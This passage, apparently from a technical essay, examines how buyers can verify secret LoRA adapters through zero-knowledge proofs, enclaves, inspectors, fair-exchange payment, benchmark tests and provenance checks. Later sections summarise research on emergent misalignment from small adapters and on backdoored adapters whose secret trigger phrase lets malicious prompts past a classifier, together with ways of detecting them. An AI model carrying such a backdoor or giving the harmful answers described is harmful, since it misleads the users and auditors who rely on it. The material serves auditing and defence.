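The first 16 combinations reveal 4,096 numbers each, and each later one adds only 16. The danger therefore comes at the sixteenth combination, when the number of answers needed falls from 4,096 to 16. A single buyer wouldn't reach this limit soon, because one combination can check all the answers in a test, but 16 cooperating buyers would.

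The contributor can avoid the disclosure by proving in zero knowledge that the hidden combination fits the answers, but this brings back the computation that a proof requires. The spot check can also run inside an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider trains or runs the model on ordinary hardware and sends the user hashes of the intermediate states. The user picks a block (a few layers over a few training steps). An enclave on the provider's side loads that block, repeats the calculation and tells the user only whether the results match.

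The enclave never needs to hold the whole model, so an ordinary processor is enough. The method covers both training and answering, and the weights stay with the provider. But the comparison tolerates small floating-point differences, and attackers exploited this kind of tolerance in proof-of-learning. The provider also has physical access to the enclave and could use TEE.fail to forge the result.

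### An inspector under contract

The contributor can instead show the adapter to an inspector who promises to keep it confidential. With the weights, the public base and the random number used to make the commitment, the inspector can confirm that the weights match the commitment, measure the rank of any change, and run whatever tests the user asks for. If the contributor also shares the training data, the inspector can check it for wrong answers or planted triggers, which a proof of training would not detect. The inspector should name the commitment in the signed findings, because otherwise the contributor could deliver a different adapter.

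Using an inspector requires no new cryptography and takes about as much computing as the tests themselves. Schnabl and colleagues note that current AI audits already rely on contracts or manual work. However, the user must trust the inspector's competence and honesty, and a contributor who pays the inspector has some influence over both. The contributor also risks a leak, and contractual penalties would not make the weights secret again. The contributor can reduce this risk by supplying an isolated machine for the inspector to use, provided the inspector can check that it runs the tests correctly.

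A program can do the parts of the inspection that don't need judgement. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an auditing program runs in an enclave and certifies properties of secret weights, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions. The certificate includes a hash of the weights. If a server later reports the same hash from its own enclave, the user knows the certificate applies to the model answering their questions.

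### Exchanging the weights for payment

After a proof or inspection satisfies the buyer, the two sides still have to exchange the weights for money. A buyer who receives the weights before paying can check them against the commitment but could then refuse to pay, and a contributor who is paid first could send a useless file.

An escrow agent can solve this by holding both the money and the weights. The agent recomputes the commitment and, if it matches, passes the weights to the buyer and the money to the contributor. The agent needs no knowledge of machine learning, because the comparison has only one right answer. But the agent sees the adapter, and both sides must trust the agent not to keep the weights or the money.

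In 2011 Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way to do without the agent, called zero-knowledge contingent payment. For an adapter, it would work as follows:

1. The contributor encrypts the weights and their random number with a fresh key, and sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of the key.
2. The contributor proves in zero knowledge that the key with this hash decrypts the file to weights that match the commitment.
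3. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that enforces simple rules. The contributor can collect the money only by publishing a key with the right hash before a deadline. After the deadline, the buyer can take the money back.
4. The contributor publishes the key and collects the money. The buyer reads the key from the ledger and decrypts the file.

The same step releases both the money and the key, so neither the buyer nor the contributor can take what they want and withhold what they owe. Other people can see the key but can't use it without the encrypted file. The contributor needs a new key, and therefore a new proof, for every buyer.

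That proof has to cover the entire adapter. Yu and colleagues needed about ten seconds for each circuit that hashed 12,288 weights and checked a fingerprint. At that rate, the 11.8 million weights of ZKLoRA's 70B adapter would take about 2.6 hours. This estimate is rough because the payment proof needs no fingerprint but must include the encryption. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli and colleagues showed that a buyer who dishonestly generates the proof system's reference string can learn part of the secret from the proof without paying.

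FairSwap, which Stefan Dziembowski, Lisa Eckey and Sebastian Faust published in 2018, avoids the large proof by letting the buyer prove fraud after receiving the key. The contributor commits to the weights with a Merkle tree, sends the encrypted file and publishes the key once the buyer has locked the payment. If the decrypted file doesn't match the tree's root, the buyer submits a short proof identifying a faulty piece, and the blockchain returns the money. An honest sale requires little more than encryption and hashing, but the buyer must check the file before a deadline, after which the contributor receives the money if the buyer hasn't complained.

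## What testing the combined model adds

An exchange like ZKLoRA's lets a user check the claim about behaviour, which is that the base model and adapter together reach a stated score or stay within stated limits. Roy and colleagues let the user choose the data, so the user can compare results on test questions with and without the adapter. But every test question also reveals part of the adapter.

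### How much text a useful score takes

Suppose an adapter would correctly answer 80% of all questions of some kind. On a random sample of n of these questions, its score will fall within 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) of 80% 95% of the time. The table gives this margin for several sample sizes, and the number of token positions the contributor has to answer if each question is 100 tokens long. The last column compares that number with 4,096, the number of independent positions that completely reveal BA for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

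| Questions | Margin (percentage points) | Token positions | Multiple of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 | 4,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 10,000 | 2.4 |
| 246 | 5.0 | 24,600 | 6 |
| 1,537 | 2.0 | 153,700 | 38 |

If the contributor stops answering just before the adapter's weights would be fully revealed, the user can ask only about 40 questions, too few to tell an adapter with 80% accuracy from one with 70%. If every question begins with the same instructions, the user learns nothing new from those token positions after the first question.

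Buyers usually want to know how much the adapter improves on the base model, which they can measure more precisely by giving both the same questions. If the adapter corrects 8% of the base model's answers and makes another 4% wrong, the gain is 4 points. To measure that gain with a margin of error of 4 points, a buyer needs about 284 questions, or 28,400 positions, which is still seven times as many as the contributor can allow while keeping the adapter's weights secret.

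Measuring loss takes much less text than scoring answers to questions, because every token provides a measurement. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which further training cut a model's loss on biomedical text by 0.33, to 0.99, and its loss on computer science text by 0.29, to 1.34. If an adapter lowers loss by a similar amount, 0.3, and the reduction varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, then 400 predictions measure the average reduction to within about 0.1. The benchmark in the ZKLoRA paper uses three sequences of five tokens, which allow only 12 predictions, so the margin of error would be almost 0.6, twice the reduction itself.

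Four hundred positions are a tenth of the number needed to solve for BA exactly, but Xie and colleagues' attack copied a film-review classifier from about 540 tokens, so even this test reveals useful information. A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. The user should also measure loss on ordinary text, because the same kind of training raised that loss from 1.19 to 1.63.

Testing also reveals information about the user's questions, which the contributor can usually reconstruct from the first-layer activations, so a private test stays private only until it is used. If the adapter fails, the contributor can train on those questions and offer a new version, which the user must test with different questions.

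Other ways of testing disclose far less. If the contributor ran the whole model and returned only the chosen letter for each four-option question, the answers to 1,537 questions would disclose at most 3,074 bits. If the contributor returned only the number of correct answers, the user would learn less than 11 bits, but would need a proof that the number is right.

### Proofs of benchmark scores

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) builds such proofs with EZKL, the software that ZKLoRA uses. The model's owner converts the model into a circuit, runs it on each test example, and makes a proof for each run. Every proof contains a hash of the secret weights, so matching hashes establish the same-adapter claim. A customer can later challenge the owner to prove an answer from the live service, and the owner fails if that proof doesn't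 contain the same hash.

The owner can publish all the proofs together. Anyone can then recompute the score, but they can also see every answer and use the answers to train an imitation. Alternatively, the owner can publish only a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score. This hides the answers, but it also hides uneven performance. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. A user with the individual answers could discover this afterwards, but a user with only the total would have to request a score for each group in advance.

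Proving was slow in 2024. A small image classifier with about 20,000 weights took 3.1 seconds per proof. A version of the language model nanoGPT with only 250,000 weights, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-2, took 2,781 seconds per proof and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Each generated token needs its own proof, so at that rate one machine would take 49 days to prove one-token answers to 1,537 questions. Solberg's system, two years later, was far faster but did not hide the weights.

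*zkLLMPoT* aims to hide the weights. The auditor chooses what to measure in advance but reveals the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the model. The measure can be the average loss, the difference in loss between two groups of texts, the loss on a single text that the model may have memorized, or a score on a safety test. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, a proof covering 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100. That is enough text for the loss measurement described above, but the 1,537-question test would need about 300 such proofs, or 11 hours of computing for a model with 13 billion weights. These times are sums of separately measured operations on artificial numbers, so a complete proof could take longer.

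An adapter's contributor would prove the loss of the base model with the adapter applied. The user could compute the loss of the public base model alone, using the same rounding. The difference between the two losses would be the adapter's proven improvement.

### Tests that the contributor knows in advance

The order of steps in *zkLLMPoT* prevents a contributor from training on the test only if the contributor could not have predicted the test texts. Waiting for the commitment before picking 500 questions from MMLU does little to help an auditor, because the contributor could have trained on all of MMLU beforehand. The auditor needs new questions, or old ones that have never been public.

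South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet and use it as a standard for everyone. But in their system and in *zkLLMPoT*, the model's owner has to see the questions to run the model on them, so each owner could learn the benchmark during its first test and pass it on. The auditor would have to draw a fresh sample from a large pool for every test, or run the test in an enclave.

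A contributor could instead choose a private benchmark and prove a score on it without revealing the questions. South and colleagues point out that such a score means nothing by itself, since the questions might all be trivial. It becomes somewhat more useful if the proof includes a hash of the benchmark, because a buyer can compare two versions of an adapter and know that both were tested on the same questions.

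Many tests also have no answer key. A user who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice has to read its replies or have another model grade them. A proof of the grader's score would also have to cover the grader's computation, which outsiders can't prove if the grader is a closed commercial model. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programming tests, where the proof would have to cover running the code that the model wrote. In these cases the contributor will probably have to release the replies and accept that somebody could train on them.

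### Small adapters that change behaviour broadly

Skipping these tests would be unsafe even when the adapter is small and the contributor has proved everything else about it, as research on emergent misalignment shows. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later teams produced the effect in many models and with many kinds of training data, in some cases with a single rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 8,192 weights, less than 0.05% as many as the matrix.

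Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared adapters of different rank on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained each on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, then collected 800 answers to eight open-ended questions that did not mention code. A second model judged which answers were coherent but harmful. The share fell as rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, so a user who had insisted on a lower rank as a precaution would have received a model that gave harmful answers more often.

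This pattern may not hold elsewhere. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one adapter per rank, and they think the pattern may also depend on how far each adapter trained. With the same data, models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Retraining all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on the insecure code had almost no effect, but retraining them on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers harmful. The training data and the base model evidently matter at least as much as the size of the change.

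Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, using risky financial advice instead of code. They multiplied the adapter's output by a large factor, using a scaling setting of 256, so limiting an adapter's rank does not limit the size of its output. They also found that the effect depends on superficial features of the data. At first, training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to fix the model, and further training on bad advice did not bring the problem back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths were matched, they could make the model misbehave again. A contributor who repairs an adapter with a little extra training should therefore test it again on varied data.

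All of these adapters could come with valid proofs of the other four claims. If the training data are secret, the user cannot see that they contain insecure code.

Testing can reveal such an adapter, but only with suitable questions and enough answers. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of a problem. Their model gave harmful answers mainly to harmless questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the user needs 28 answers if 10.4% are harmful and 229 if 1.3% are.

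A single overall rate can also hide how a model misbehaves. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. Their benchmark has 3,202 items, and they excluded those that resembled the training data. For almost every dataset, they also trained a control adapter on the same prompts with good answers, to check that the bad answers caused the change rather than the fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

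An auditor could ask for all eight rates instead of one, and the contributor would reveal little more. Even if each rate is a count out of 4,000 answers, the eight together disclose less than 100 bits. The grading is harder to prove because Domingues and colleagues used two judges, one of them a closed commercial model.

### Adapters with hidden triggers

An adapter with a backdoor is harder to catch, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small Qwen model to recognise prompts that contain malicious instructions. Some of them also learned to let through any prompt that contained a secret phrase. A clean adapter and a backdoored one both classified 95.7% of an ordinary test correctly, even though the backdoored one let through every malicious prompt with the phrase. A proof of that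 test score would be equally valid for both adapters.

A stricter rank limit reduced the problem but did not remove it. With the same training data, the trigger worked 53% of the time on average at rank 8, and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on the ordinary test was about the same at all three ranks.

Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors by adding many phrases to ordinary prompts and looking for any that changed the answers unusually often. This worked perfectly on 34 adapters when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still detected 83 to 87% of the backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. A different kind of trigger made one of the method's two statistics useless. The method requires only the model's answers, so a user could apply it to a private adapter.

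Inspecting an adapter's weights can reveal a backdoor without guessing its trigger. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier that told them apart almost perfectly in most cases. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used only 20 numbers per adapter, five statistics of BA for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Several of these statistics measure how strongly the change is concentrated in a few directions. For each of three base models, a simple classifier then sorted 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters without error.

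After fifty correct detections, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade the check. Sun and colleagues tested five ways of disguising an adapter and report that their classifier withstood them. A checker made for one model may be unreliable on another. In Lelle's tests, a statistic of the weights separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a base with 1.5 billion weights, but scored 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight base, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

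A buyer of a private adapter can't run these checks, but an inspector or a program in an enclave can. The contributor could also prove in zero knowledge that the committed weights pass. The classifier is tiny, so most of the work would go into proving that the 20 statistics were computed correctly. The buyer and contributor would have to agree on the checker beforehand, so a dishonest contributor could train the adapter to pass it.

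### Limiting how far the outputs can move

Shang and colleagues mention that a difference claim can imply a claim about behaviour. If the norm of the change is at most ε, the model's output can move by at most Lε, where L is the greatest distance the output can move per unit of change in the weights. They add that the bound "can be conservative".

The bound has slack because it must allow for the worst direction an activation could take, even if real text never produces it. For example, let BA have the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), so its norm is √50, or about 7.1. The length of BAx is at most this norm times the length of x, so for one matrix L is the length of the activation. The activations (3, −1) and (1, 3) both have length √10, so the bound for both is √50 × √10, or about 22.4. For the first, BAx = (10, 20), whose length equals the bound. For the second, BAx = (0, 0), so the adapter has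 no effect.

Later layers make the bound much looser, because it multiplies their worst cases together. In their GPT-2 experiment, Shang and colleagues allowed a change of norm 3.0 to each feedforward matrix (the large matrices outside attention). GPT-2 normalizes the 768 numbers entering a feedforward block to a length of about 28, before a learned rescaling. A change of norm 3.0 to the block's first matrix can therefore move that matrix's output by about 83. If the rest of the layer does not amplify this difference and each of the 11 later layers can at most double it, the final scores could move by about 170,000.

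A lead of only 3 in these scores makes one token 20 times as probable as another, so a bound of 170,000 doesn't limit which token the model chooses. The policy would need an ε of about 0.00004, some 80,000 times stricter than the experiment's, to guarantee that the model keeps its first choice whenever that choice leads by 3. Few useful adapters could meet that limit, since their purpose is to change the model's choices. The doubling is an assumption, and Shang and colleagues report no measured value of L, but the bound would still be far too loose with much smaller growth per layer.

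An auditor could measure L on a sample of real texts instead of assuming the worst case. That would give a more realistic figure but no guarantee for other texts, and the auditor might as well test the adapter itself. A small Lε would show only that the model still behaves much like the base, and would not help a buyer decide whether a large change was an improvement.

### Inferring the base model from answers

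Answers can also provide evidence about which base model a company is running. This matters when a contributor hosts a merged model and claims it comes from a particular public base. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the hosted model, the claimed base and a set of unrelated control models. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete those the same way. They then count how often the hosted model produces the same next token as each of the other models. If it agrees with the claimed base significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it descends from that base.

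Suppose the hosted model agrees with the claimed base on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a billion tries. Heavy fine-tuning makes the hosted model less like its base, so its agreement with the base might fall to 310. Chance could easily explain the remaining gap of 10, and the tester would need more than 11,000 prompts to show that a difference of one percentage point was real.

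In two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs that the test called related really were, and it found 80 to 90% of all related pairs. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, so the rates for larger ones may differ. Nikolić and colleagues report that extensive fine-tuning can make the test miss related pairs, and that models trained on similar data can look related when they are not, which is why the choice of controls matters. With these error rates, a result from this test would justify asking a company for an explanation, but an accusation of fraud needs stronger evidence.

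The test also assumes the company isn't trying to defeat it. A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), makes the same assumption. It builds a fingerprint from the known model's scores for possible next tokens, and then needs only text from the suspect model. A company that recognised the fingerprint queries could answer them with a different model.

These tests are less informative when the user attaches an unmerged adapter to their own copy of the base, because they detect the base that produced the answers, which may not be the one the contributor trained on. If the contributor trained the adapter on Llama 3 and the user attaches it to Llama 3.1, most of the computation comes from Llama 3.1, so the outputs will probably resemble that model's.

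The dispute over whether Reflection 70B came from Llama 3.1 or the older Llama 3 shows how much access to the weights helps. Outsiders could compare the published weights directly with both versions. Two such similar models would have been hard to tell apart by their outputs, and poorly chosen controls could have made either look like the parent.

Outsiders could see only the answers from HyperWrite's private version, but they could still have sent it and the published file the same prompts, with random sampling switched off on both. If the two had been the same model, they would have chosen the same next token almost every time, apart from small floating-point differences. Frequent disagreement would have shown that the good scores came from something other than the published file. Testers could have identified that other model only if they had included it, or a close relative, in the comparison.
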